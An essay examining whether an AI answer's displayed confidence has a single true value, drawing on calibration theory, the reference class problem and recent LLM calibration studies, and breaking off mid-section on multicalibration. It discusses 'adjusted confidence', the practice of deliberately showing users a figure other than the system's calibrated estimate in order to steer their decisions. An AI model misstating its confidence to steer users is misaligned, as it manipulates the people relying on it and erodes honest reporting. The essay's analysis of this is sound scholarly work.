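# Whether an AI's answer has one true confidence number

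## What does an AI's confidence number claim?

A confidence number is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that an AI system gives for its answer being correct. A chatbot might reply that two medicines are safe to take together and display "75%" beside the reply. A program that reads X-rays might label a shadow as a tumour with 92% confidence. The user relies on the number to decide whether to act on the answer, check it or ignore it.

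Engineers obtain these numbers in several ways. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece, and engineers can combine those probabilities into a score for the whole answer. They can also ask the model the same question twenty times and count how often it gives the same answer, or have it write a percentage after its answer. These raw scores are often too high or too low, so engineers usually correct them using past answers that somebody has checked. They find how often the answers with a raw score of, say, 90% were right, and display that rate instead of 90%. The corrected number therefore depends on a record of past cases, which causes most of the problems discussed below.

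People can misuse even a well-calibrated confidence number. Some see 75%, trust their own weaker judgement and reject advice that would have helped them, while others treat 90% as certainty. Some designers therefore propose adjusted confidence, which means displaying a number that differs from the system's best calibrated estimate in order to affect how people use the advice. If doctors reject too many correct answers at 75%, for example, displaying 80% might lead to better decisions. Researchers have tried such adjustments in experiments. The obvious objection, that 80% is false because the estimate was 75%, assumes that the answer has a true confidence number. Philosophers have disputed a similar assumption since the nineteenth century, mostly in relation to life insurance.

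### Calibration

The usual standard for confidence numbers is calibration. Write $C$ for the number that the system displays and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ if the answer is correct and $Y=0$ if it is wrong. A system is calibrated if, for every number $p$ that it displays,

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p)=p.$$

If a system is calibrated, three quarters of the answers it displays at 75% are right, as are nine in ten of those it displays at 90%. Calibration is a property of a long run of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. One wrong answer at 75% doesn't count against the system's calibration, since a quarter of such answers should be wrong.

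Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that a fraction $\mu$ of all the system's answers are correct, and that the system displays $\mu$ every time, whatever the question. Then there is only one displayed value to check. The condition $C=\mu$ holds for every answer, so it filters nothing out, and

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=\mu)=P(Y=1)=\mu.$$

A system that displays 75% on every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is nearly useless because users can't tell from the number which answers to check. An imaginary system with perfect foresight, which displays 100% on every correct answer and 0% on every wrong one, is also perfectly calibrated. The same correct answer could therefore get 75% from one calibrated system and 100% from another, so calibration alone can't determine the right number for a particular answer.

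A stricter standard is calibration within groups, which asks for calibration separately inside each of several named groups. With $G$ for the group that an answer falls in, the condition is

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p,\; G=g)=p$$

for every group $g$ on the list and every number $p$ that the system displays in that group. The system that always displays its average fails this test as soon as two groups on the list have different success rates. But somebody has to write the list, and the formula is silent on what belongs there.

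### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn faced the same gap when he asked whether a man called John Smith will die within the year. Nobody can know that, so Venn asked instead what proportion of men in Smith's circumstances die within a year, which statistics can answer. But the answer depends on which circumstances we count. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith could belong to all three groups, and each figure, though correct for its group, gives him a different chance of surviving.

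Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one group lies inside another. He recommended using the narrowest group that has enough cases to give a stable rate. The difficulty is worse when groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis), and that Smith is a consumptive Englishman. The two statistics are compatible, but they point in opposite directions for Smith. Nearly all consumptive Englishmen might die there, or nearly all might recover. Venn conceded that in practice anyone would go by Smith's tuberculosis and ignore his nationality, but he pointed out that this relies on medical knowledge from outside the two statistics. He also noticed that an insurance office could use either statistic to set Smith's premium and still balance its books in the long run, as long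 as the mix of its customers did not change. The office therefore could not tell from its accounts which statistic was right for Smith.

The term "reference class" comes from the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate one uses as the probability for a new case. In a passage quoted in Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Reichenbach observed that "An individual thing or event may be incorporated into many reference classes", and that different probabilities will result. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many groups with different rates, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the rate that applies to it.

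Bolinger discusses a standard puzzle about gatecrashers that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. An event has sold 25 tickets, but 500 people are in the stands, including Alfred. With no other evidence, the chance that he failed to pay is 95%. That number looks solid because the example considers only one group. The published version of the article adds a second example, in which the number looks less solid because Alfred also belongs to smaller groups. This time 1,000 people are in the stands and 10 of them paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts and three Canadians, and Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout.

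| Group that contains Alfred | People | Paid | Chance that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stands | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |

(The invented figures have a quirk. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one Canadian former scout must have paid. If Alfred is the only one in the stands, he paid. With eleven payers in the crowd instead of ten, that inference disappears and the three-way conflict stays.)

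Bolinger holds that a person may set their credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) to match a group's rate only if they have some justification for treating that group as the relevant one. Without that justification, there is no clear way to get from the statistic to a rational credence. Knowledge of causes can sometimes provide it. For example, a doctor may rely on the rate of cancer among tumours of a certain size and shape, because size and shape track the causes that make a tumour cancerous. Predictions about people are more contentious because someone like Alfred can choose to act unlike the rest of his group, so some philosophers demand more before accepting a group as relevant to a person.

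The philosopher Alan Hájek separates two questions about reference classes. The metaphysical question is whether there is a right class, so that Alfred, for example, has one probability of not having paid as a plain fact. The epistemological question is how anyone would know which class it is. Hájek himself thinks the metaphysical question dissolves, because every probability is conditional on something. The distinction matters a great deal for adjusted confidence. If an AI's answer has a right class that nobody can identify, the displayed number may be false even though nobody could ever show it. If the answer has no right class, there may be no true number for the displayed one to match. Arguments that engineers cannot find the right class support only the conclusion that nobody knows the true number, not that there isn't one.

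Hájek argues that the problem extends well beyond theories that define probability as a frequency in a group, and Bolinger summarizes how. Propensity theories treat a probability as a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone still has to specify the set-up. Logical theories measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so they require a choice of evidence. The classical theory divides the possibilities into equal cases, and it gives no answer until someone has chosen the division.

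### A pharmacist and a rare drug

In an invented example, an AI system answers questions about drugs. Its engineers have a record of 1,000 past answers that the system displayed with 75% confidence, and pharmacologists have since checked every one.

| Group of past answers | Answers | Right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| A pharmacist asked | 300 | 252 | 84% |
| The question concerned a rare drug | 200 | 120 | 60% |
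| A pharmacist asked about a rare drug | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The display was perfectly calibrated overall, since 750 of the 1,000 answers were right, but not within groups. Its number was 9 points too low for pharmacists and 15 points too high for people who asked about rare drugs.

Two designers try to fix this. One sorts answers by who is asking, and displays 84% to pharmacists and 71% to everyone else (498 right out of 700). The other sorts by subject, and displays 60% for rare drugs and 79% for common ones (630 right out of 800). On the record, and up to rounding, both displays are calibrated overall, and each is calibrated within the groups its designer chose. But when a pharmacist asks about a rare drug, the first display shows 84% and the second shows 60% for the same answer.

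Venn would advise using the narrowest group, pharmacists who asked about rare drugs, which gives 70%. But that group has only ten answers, and if two of the three wrong ones had been right, the rate would be 90%. Bolinger's test of relevance does not settle the matter either. Pharmacists presumably word their questions more precisely than other people, which makes the questions easier to answer, and rare drugs presumably appear in fewer of the texts the system learned from. Both are plausible causal explanations, so both groups pass the test, but it gives no weights for combining them.

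Finally, suppose the designers notice that pharmacists reject too many correct answers when the system displays 75%. They raise the number a little, so when the pharmacist asks about the rare drug, the system displays 80%.

### What could make 80% true?

No row of the record has a rate of 80%, though the rates range from 60% to 84%. Whether the 80% figure is false depends on what would make it true, and there are at least five possible answers.

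The simplest fact a confidence number could correspond to is the outcome, whether the answer is correct. On that view, only 100% and 0% can ever be true, so 80% is always false, as are 75% and every other calibrated number short of perfect foresight. An objection to adjusted confidence on this ground would therefore apply equally to the unadjusted display. Outcomes are better suited to grading numbers than to making them true. The standard grade is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0), where lower is better. If the pharmacist's answer is correct, 80% scores 0.04 and 75% scores 0.0625; if it is wrong, 80% scores 0.64 and 75% scores 0.5625. Over many answers with a success rate $r$, the expected score of a display $p$ is $(p-r)^2+r(1-r)$, so 80% has a better expected score than 75% exactly when $r$ is above 77.5%. The adjusted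 number scores better among pharmacists but worse in the other three rows of the record, so the comparison still depends on the choice of group.

A physical chance, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying within the hour, could also make the number true. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) defines a probability as the long-run frequency that almost all initial conditions of a physical system would produce. On this definition, a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads because nearly every way of starting a long series of tosses leads to about half heads. But Hubert accepts that this covers only part of the way people talk about probability and that the rest needs another account. The pharmacist's 80% seems to belong to the rest, because whether the two drugs interact was a fact before she typed her question. A system that picks its words partly at random may have had a chance of producing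 a correct answer, but that chance no longer applies once the answer is on the screen, because the answer is then either right or wrong.

Many engineers would say that the number reports a rate in some group, and the correction step makes this the natural reading. "Of the answers to pharmacists, 84% were right" is true, but a screen that shows only "84%" leaves out the group, and a pharmacist reading it can't tell which group is meant. This reading also needs a limit on which groups count. Without one, almost any number comes out true, because a designer can nearly always find a group of past answers that resemble the new one in some respect and were right at that rate, such as answers to pharmacists' questions from March or to questions of fewer than twelve words. If only one group counts, the number is either true or false. Choosing the correct limit is the reference class problem again.

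Perhaps the number reports the system's own credence, as a person's "I'm 80% sure" reports a state of mind. On this reading, an adjusted number of 80% is false if the system's credence was 75%, much as the person's remark would be false if they were privately less sure. This requires the system to have exactly one credence, but different methods for extracting a score may disagree. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read a probability for a single patient as a credence, partly to escape the difficulties with groups. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller misplaces the difficulty, which lies in deciding which objective considerations should bear on the judgement. That seems right for AI too, since learning that a system has a credence of 80% tells the pharmacist about the system when she wanted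 to know about the drug. Hájek makes a related complaint that theories of probability that do escape the reference class problem leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions.

Last, 80% could be true because it is the credence the evidence supports, whatever the system's internal state. This comes closest to what a pharmacist would hope the number means, which is how confident someone should be if they had the whole record and reasoned well. The objection is also strongest on this reading. If the evidence supports only 70%, then 80% misstates it, and good intentions about how pharmacists use advice do not change that. But the evidence in this case is 252 out of 300, 120 out of 200, 7 out of 10 and 750 out of 1,000, and there is a plausible reason to care about each. Someone who gives most weight to the pharmacists could arrive at 80% in good faith, and someone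 who gives more weight to the rare drugs could arrive at 65%. Either at least one of them is reasoning badly, or the evidence supports more than one number.

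## How much does the right number change with the group an answer is put in?

The gaps between groups in the pharmacist's record were invented, and they would hardly matter if real groups differed by only a point or two. Researchers have measured some gaps that small and others far larger, including one of about 40 points between answers with nearly the same displayed number.

### Same subject, same number, different reasoning

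Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, brought group-wise calibration to language models. Their example is a chatbot that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies academic citations for theorems in an advanced branch of mathematics. It will presumably be right much more often about the capitals, so confidence numbers that are calibrated overall can be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, as in the pharmacist's record. They use multicalibration, which requires the numbers to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups that may overlap.

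Hospital patients can be grouped by the age and sex in their records, but chat messages have no such fields. Detommaso and colleagues therefore grouped messages by clustering those with similar content and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. They also conceded that a probability for a single answer "may not be a coherent probabilistic notion", since the answer may simply be right or wrong.

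Grouping answers by subject misses a lot. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on four benchmarks (standard question sets with known answers). MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro have multiple-choice questions, while TriviaQA and PopQA have questions with short factual answers. The model was right on 83% of MMLU, 75% of MMLU-Pro, 62% of TriviaQA and 21% of PopQA. To get a raw confidence score, the researchers showed the model its own answer, had it judge the answer true or false, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words.

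They then sorted the answers by subject and by reasoning. To sort by subject, they used software to cluster questions with similar meanings, which gave 39 overlapping groups on MMLU. To sort by reasoning, they had a second model, Gemma4-31B, answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible, or retracted an earlier claim. The second model was not given the correct answer, so its labels describe the reasoning without leaking the result.

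One cell of the results shows how much a subject group can hide. After correcting the scores by subject, the researchers looked at MMLU answers about computer security with confidence numbers between 70% and 80%. (They published the percentages and the count of 53. The other counts follow from these.)

| Computer-security answers at 70–80% | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
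| All | 87 | 65 | 74.7% | 76.1% |
| Reasoning weighed several plausible answers | 34 | 17 | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| The rest | 53 | 48 | 90.6% | 76.4% |

The display was off by only 1.4 points for the subject as a whole, but it gave almost the same number to groups of answers that were right half the time and groups that were right nine times in ten.

These are small groups, so luck could account for part of the difference. If a group has $n$ answers and a success rate $r$, the standard error (how far an observed rate typically strays from the long-run rate) is about

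$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 8.6 points for the 34 answers and 4 points for the 53. The gap between the two groups is more than four times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers presented this cell as an illustration, and they had hundreds of pairs of subject and reasoning question to choose from. Striking gaps picked from hundreds tend to be smaller when measured again, so I expect the real gap to be less than 40 points, though probably still large.

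The results for whole benchmarks don't depend on one cell. The table gives Brier scores on answers the researchers set aside for testing. The top row, calculated from the accuracies above, is the score for displaying the model's average accuracy on every answer.

| What the display is based on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, shown every time | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
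| Raw score, corrected on all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected within subject groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected within reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected within both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the score corrected on all answers together was barely better than reporting the average for every answer. Reasoning groups helped more than subject groups on three of the four benchmarks, while subject groups helped more on PopQA. In the worst PopQA subject group, the overall correction left a squared gap of 0.436 between confidence and accuracy, or a typical gap of about 66 percentage points. Correcting by subject reduced the worst group's squared gap to 0.090, or a typical gap of about 30 points.

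Correcting by subject lowered the average MMLU subject group's squared gap only from 0.011 to 0.008. An MMLU group has only about 160 test answers on average, spread over ten bands of confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated display would have a squared gap somewhere between 0.005 and 0.01 by chance. The subject gaps on MMLU could therefore be mostly noise, unlike those on PopQA.

### Task and difficulty

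*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the real one. The researchers then look up the actual probability in US government life tables. LifeEval can have an agreed correct number because its questions give only the person's sex and age. Unlike Venn's example, they don't mention tuberculosis or Madeira, so only one reference class is available.

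The researchers tested 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. On the hardest version, a guess within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of being correct was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

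A single correction would make some of the models' confidence numbers worse. Across LifeEval and five other question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every number would help on the hard LifeEval questions, but it would lower the 20-year confidence figure from 80.5% to 71.5% when it should have gone up. Among the other sets, the models' numbers were too high on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but too low on science trivia and reading comprehension for every model except the smallest.

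The size of the effect depends a lot on the model. In LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, stated 53.5% confidence on average when the actual figure was 54.2%. The six chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, stated nearly the same confidence however hard the question was. Better models seem to have less of this problem, though the life tables may have been in their training data, which would make LifeEval easier than it looks. The allowed margin in LifeEval also shows how hard each question is. A user's question about a drug has no such label, so somebody would have to judge its difficulty before grouping by it.

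Newer models still vary by task. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions of each of four types:

- physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a wrong answer
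- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
- facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated 25%, the chance of a blind guess among four options, but they were right considerably more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated of the 15, was far too confident about the physical situations and the book words, yet slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types. Each type has only 50 questions, so the standard error is about 6 points at 75% accuracy, and the researchers' three runs of the same questions add little precision. A gap between confidence and accuracy of less than about 12 points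 in one type could easily be chance.

Correcting an AI's confidence scores with a record from a different task can make them worse. Fedorova and colleagues also applied corrections learned on one benchmark to another. The uncorrected scores on MMLU had a Brier score of 0.233. A correction learned on MMLU itself improved that to 0.137, but one learned on PopQA, where the model is usually wrong, worsened it to 0.439. Displaying 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25. Adding reasoning groups to the PopQA correction brought the score down to 0.269. Using reasoning groups without subject groups brought it down to 0.240, still slightly worse than the uncorrected score.

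### The person reading the number

Benchmark questions don't come from particular users, so tests like these can't show whether a chatbot is right more often for pharmacists than for patients. That gap was large in the invented record. Measuring any real difference would require sorting a chatbot's answers to real users by who asked and checking each one.

Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, have studied a different fact about the user, namely how confident they are before seeing the system's number. Suppose the pharmacist reads each answer, forms her own view of whether it is right, and only then looks at the display. In this invented record, the display shows either 60% or 80%.

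| Her own view | Display shows 60% | Display shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 56 of 80 right (70%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) |
| Confident | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 72 of 80 right (90%) |
| Both together | 60 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |

The display is perfectly calibrated. Her own view is informative too, since 76 of the 100 answers she felt confident about were right, against 64 of the 100 she doubted. If she cares equally about accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, her best policy gets 156 of the 200 decisions right. But when she is doubtful, that policy requires her to accept the answers marked 60% and reject those marked 80%, which is not how people normally use a confidence number. If she trusts an answer more whenever the number or her own confidence is higher, the best she can do is accept everything, which gets 140 right.

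Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that infinitely many situations have this structure. It can arise even when the system's number is exactly the probability given everything the system knows, because the user may know something that the system doesn't. The property they want instead is alignment. Write $H$ for the user's own confidence and $C$ for the displayed number, as before. The two are aligned if

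$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h,\; C=p) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid H=h',\; C=p')$$

whenever $h \le h'$ and $p \le p'$. In words, when both the user and the system are more confident, the answer must be at least as likely to be right. This constrains only the order of the success rates, so many different displays can satisfy it.

They also proved that calibration within groups is enough for alignment if answers are grouped by the user's own confidence. In the pharmacist's table, that means showing 70% or 40% when she is doubtful and 20% or 90% when she is confident. An answer previously shown with 80% would show 40% to a doubtful user and 90% to a confident one, and both numbers would be calibrated.

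To see whether this happens in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans who had advice from an AI system. The participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The two kinds of confidence were almost aligned on the city task, with a single violation, while the worst violation on the income task was about 30 points. The city task was also the only one where people with AI advice did better than the AI system alone. This fits the theory, but I'd put little weight on the exact figures. Each task had only about 32 items, and the analysis split them into eight bands of AI confidence, so a few odd items could produce a large violation. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution too.

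Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's follow-up experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), used a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how confident they were. Then they saw the AI system's probability of red and could change their guess. The system was perfectly calibrated by design, but it showed the same number for two kinds of pile, one with a slightly higher share of red cards than the number and one with a slightly lower share. The exact probability of red for each pile was its share of red cards, so the displayed number was always slightly off.

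The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, when the AI number understated how red a pile was, the player tended to see too many black cards. When their first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. Part of this large difference may be due to the different cards they saw. The fourth group is a cleaner test because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had corrected the AI numbers within levels of player confidence, using data from 302 other participants. The correction cut the worst violation from 20 points to 12 but raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been good and weak when it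 had been poor.

Alignment may also affect how fast people learn when to trust a system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total loss over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $|H|$ levels of user confidence and $|B|$ possible AI numbers, no learning method can in general guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{|H|\cdot|B|\cdot T}$. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\cdot T\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $|B|$. For example, someone with four levels of confidence and a display with 100 possible numbers would have to learn about 400 combinations without alignment, but only four cutoffs with it, one for each confidence level.

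### Which gaps would change a decision?

That depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. If acting on a right answer gains $g$ and acting on a wrong one costs $c$, acting pays when the probability that the answer is right is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right answer gains, the cutoff for answering is 80% confidence. Choosing one group over another changes the decision only when the cutoff falls between the two groups' accuracy rates.

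The computer-security gap would change a lot of decisions. A user with an 80% cutoff would ignore all 87 answers because their displayed confidence was below 80%, including a group of 53 of which 48 were right. A user with a 60% cutoff would act on all 87, including 34 that were no better than a coin toss. In LifeEval, the hard questions had the larger gap, 34% against 10%, but few people act on odds that low. The smaller gap on the easy questions, 80.5% against 92%, would matter to anyone with a cutoff of 85% or 90%, which is common enough in medicine.

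The 2-point gain in the card game is so small that it would rarely change anyone's decision. The average subject gap on MMLU and most gaps between question types in *Confidence Bench* could be due to chance, because the samples are small.

By the same standard, the gap between the pharmacists' 84% and the rare drugs' 60% in the invented record is real, since the standard errors are about 2 and 3.5 points. But the seven right answers out of ten in Venn's narrowest group are compatible with any long-run rate from about 40% to 89%, which includes 60%, 75%, 80% and 84%.

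## Can finer groups or more data single out one number?

One natural reply to the reference class problem is that the true confidence number for the answer to the pharmacist is the success rate in the narrowest group that contains it. The record has only ten answers to pharmacists about rare drugs, but this looks like a shortage of data that a longer record would fix.

### The narrowest group

Venn's advice became the standard rule through Reichenbach, who recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowness and reliability conflict, because each detail added to the description of a class leaves fewer cases in it.

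The earlier range of 40% to 89% for the long-run rate behind the ten answers came from a common approximation. An exact calculation gives a wider range, with any rate from roughly 35% to 93% compatible with the record. If the rate were 35%, seven or more answers out of ten would be right in about one batch in 40, and if it were 93%, seven or fewer would be right about as rarely.

A broad group can even give the better estimate for a narrow one. Let $r$ be the long-run rate in the narrow group, $n$ the number of cases in it and $R$ the rate in the broad group. The observed rate in the narrow group typically misses $r$ by its standard error, while the broad group's rate misses it by $|R-r|$. The narrow group gives the smaller typical error only if

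$$|R-r| > \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a group has ten answers and the overall rate is 75%. If the group's true rate $r$ is between about 60% and 86%, the overall rate has a lower expected squared error than the group's observed rate. Unless pharmacists with rare-drug questions are very unusual, 75% will tend to be closer to their true rate than the 70% observed in their ten answers.

More data does help here. About 320 answers from the narrow group would be enough to estimate its success rate to within 5 points either way. Since one answer in a hundred belongs to that group, the engineers would have to check about 32,000 answers, which a large company could do. But short questions also differ from long ones, and questions about children differ from questions about adults, so the group can be divided further. Twenty yes-or-no features like these would divide the record into about a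 million groups, most of them empty. The narrowest group contains only the pharmacist's answer, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%.

An American court once based an estimate on a group of one, the defendant himself. Police arrested Charles Shonubi at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence showed at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total for all eight, so the court multiplied the amount from the last trip by eight. The judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The government then used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses the objections to that choice, since the class could also have been all smugglers at the airport, smugglers in general, or even toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge,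 which was Shonubi's day job.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to limit narrowness with a test of relevance. A feature $F$ is relevant within a group $G$ if adding it changes the probability of the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid G, F) \neq P(Y=1 \mid G).$$

Salmon advised dividing the cases by every relevant feature and no irrelevant one. The result is a homogeneous class, which no further feature can split into parts with different rates. This presumably rules out the toll collectors and the day of the week on which the pharmacist typed her question, but it keeps her profession and the rarity of the drug, so Salmon's test leads back to the ten answers. Finding out whether a feature is relevant also takes data. Salmon distinguished classes that no known feature can divide from classes that no feature at all can divide. People can only use the known features, so the resulting number changes as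 they learn more.

### Deep networks as a way of choosing

Buchholz argues that some deep neural networks (models with many layers of adjustable weights) can overcome particular cases of the reference class problem. Legal scholars had already proposed treating the choice of a reference class as a choice of variables for a statistical model. This can work when there are few variables, as in Shonubi's case. When there are thousands of relevant variables and fewer examples than variables, a classical model that includes them all will overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its data and predicts new examples badly. A model with few variables avoids overfitting but leaves out relevant ones.

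Large networks often escape this trade-off. Many fit every case in their training data exactly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training method tends to produce small weights, which leaves irrelevant features with little or no influence. Buchholz relates the networks' success to three older requirements for a reference class. Thousands of features per case make the class narrow, many cases make it reliable, and the tendency to discard irrelevant features makes it homogeneous in roughly Salmon's sense.

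Buchholz makes a modest claim about tasks with a lot of data, such as recognising images. He looks for a well-justified class rather than a provably correct one. He accepts that training can stop short of the best fit and that tiny changes to an input can fool some networks.

The accuracy of deep networks gives less support to a single confidence number than it seems to. A network can predict labels very well but state probabilities poorly. One that fits its training data exactly is in effect certain about every case in it, so engineers have to measure its confidence on other cases, which they need to group. Fedorova and colleagues tested a chatbot, which is also a deep network, and even after correction it gave nearly the same number to answers that were right half the time and answers that were right nine times in ten. High accuracy also doesn't pick out one network, because training starts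 from random weights and several networks can reach about the same accuracy while disagreeing about particular cases.

### Calibration within every group

If choosing one group is so hard, perhaps a display could be calibrated within all of them at once. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that only a perfect predictor can do this. The proof is short. Suppose that a calibrated system displays some number $p$ strictly between 0% and 100%. Some of the answers that it displays at $p$ are wrong. Let $G$ be the group of those wrong answers. Then

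$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p,\; G)=0\neq p,$$

so the system is not calibrated within $G$. The only display that passes for every group shows 100% on each right answer and 0% on each wrong one.

Somebody has to decide which descriptions count as legitimate groups, and a display can be calibrated only within those groups. Banning any mention of correctness doesn't help much. It rules out "the wrong answers", a group nobody can identify when the number appears on the screen, but a list of exact question wordings can pick out the same answers from a finite record.

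Hu disputes a claim that writers on fair algorithms often make, that if risk scores are calibrated within groups, a score "means the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu's counterexample is Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8, which stands for an 80% risk. The table gives the actual rate of the outcome among people with that score. Each of its eight cells represents the same number of people.

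| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, age and the two combined. Emily's risk is 80% when she is grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% when grouped with women, and 70% when grouped with white women of 20. Calibration within race and age therefore does not settle what her score of 8 means. Hu doubts that using the narrowest group settles it either, since that rule is at best a partial guide and learning that Emily has a disability, for example, could change her risk again.

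Hu adds that the fairness argument works only in very odd circumstances. To be sure that calibration fixes the meaning of everyone's score, a judge would have to know that the list of groups includes the right reference class for each person. But a judge with a general method for finding those classes could look up the rates directly and wouldn't need the calibration guarantee. A defender might instead claim only that scores mean the same thing on average for women and for men. Hu says this is little comfort to someone like Emily, who has to live with a decision about her own case.

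Likewise, a confidence display may show a rate that holds for pharmacists as a group, but that rate does not determine the chance that a particular pharmacist's answer is right. Calibration within groups can still be useful even if Hu's argument holds, and Hu accepts that adding groups can make predictions more accurate.

### Equally accurate models

Predictive multiplicity, a problem in computer science closely related to the reference class problem, occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case. A model here is any rule that turns a description of a case into a number. The usual formal definition considers every model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than that of a baseline model. Multiplicity exists if any of these models gives a different prediction from the baseline for some case.

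In the pharmacist example, one designer's display sorts by user and has a Brier score of 0.184 on the record, while the other's sorts by subject and scores 0.182. With 1,000 answers, a gap that small could easily be luck, yet the displays differ by 24 points when a pharmacist asks about a rare drug.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a medical example of the problem, a comparison of three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. Guidelines agreed that aspirin helps people at high risk and not people at low risk. The scores used similar risk factors but came from different datasets. When researchers applied all three to a nationally representative population, the advice depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin. The scores agreed more often about men than about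 women.

### Correcting one group at a time

Multicalibration is the most developed attempt to respect many groups at once. Its standard method, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, repeats a simple correction. Engineers choose a list of groups, which may overlap, and compare the average displayed number in each group with the success rate there. If a group is too far off, they add the difference to every number in that group. Then they check the list again, since the correction may have disturbed another group, and they continue until every group on the list is within a chosen tolerance. (For full calibration they also include groups such as "pharmacists' answers displayed at 80%".)

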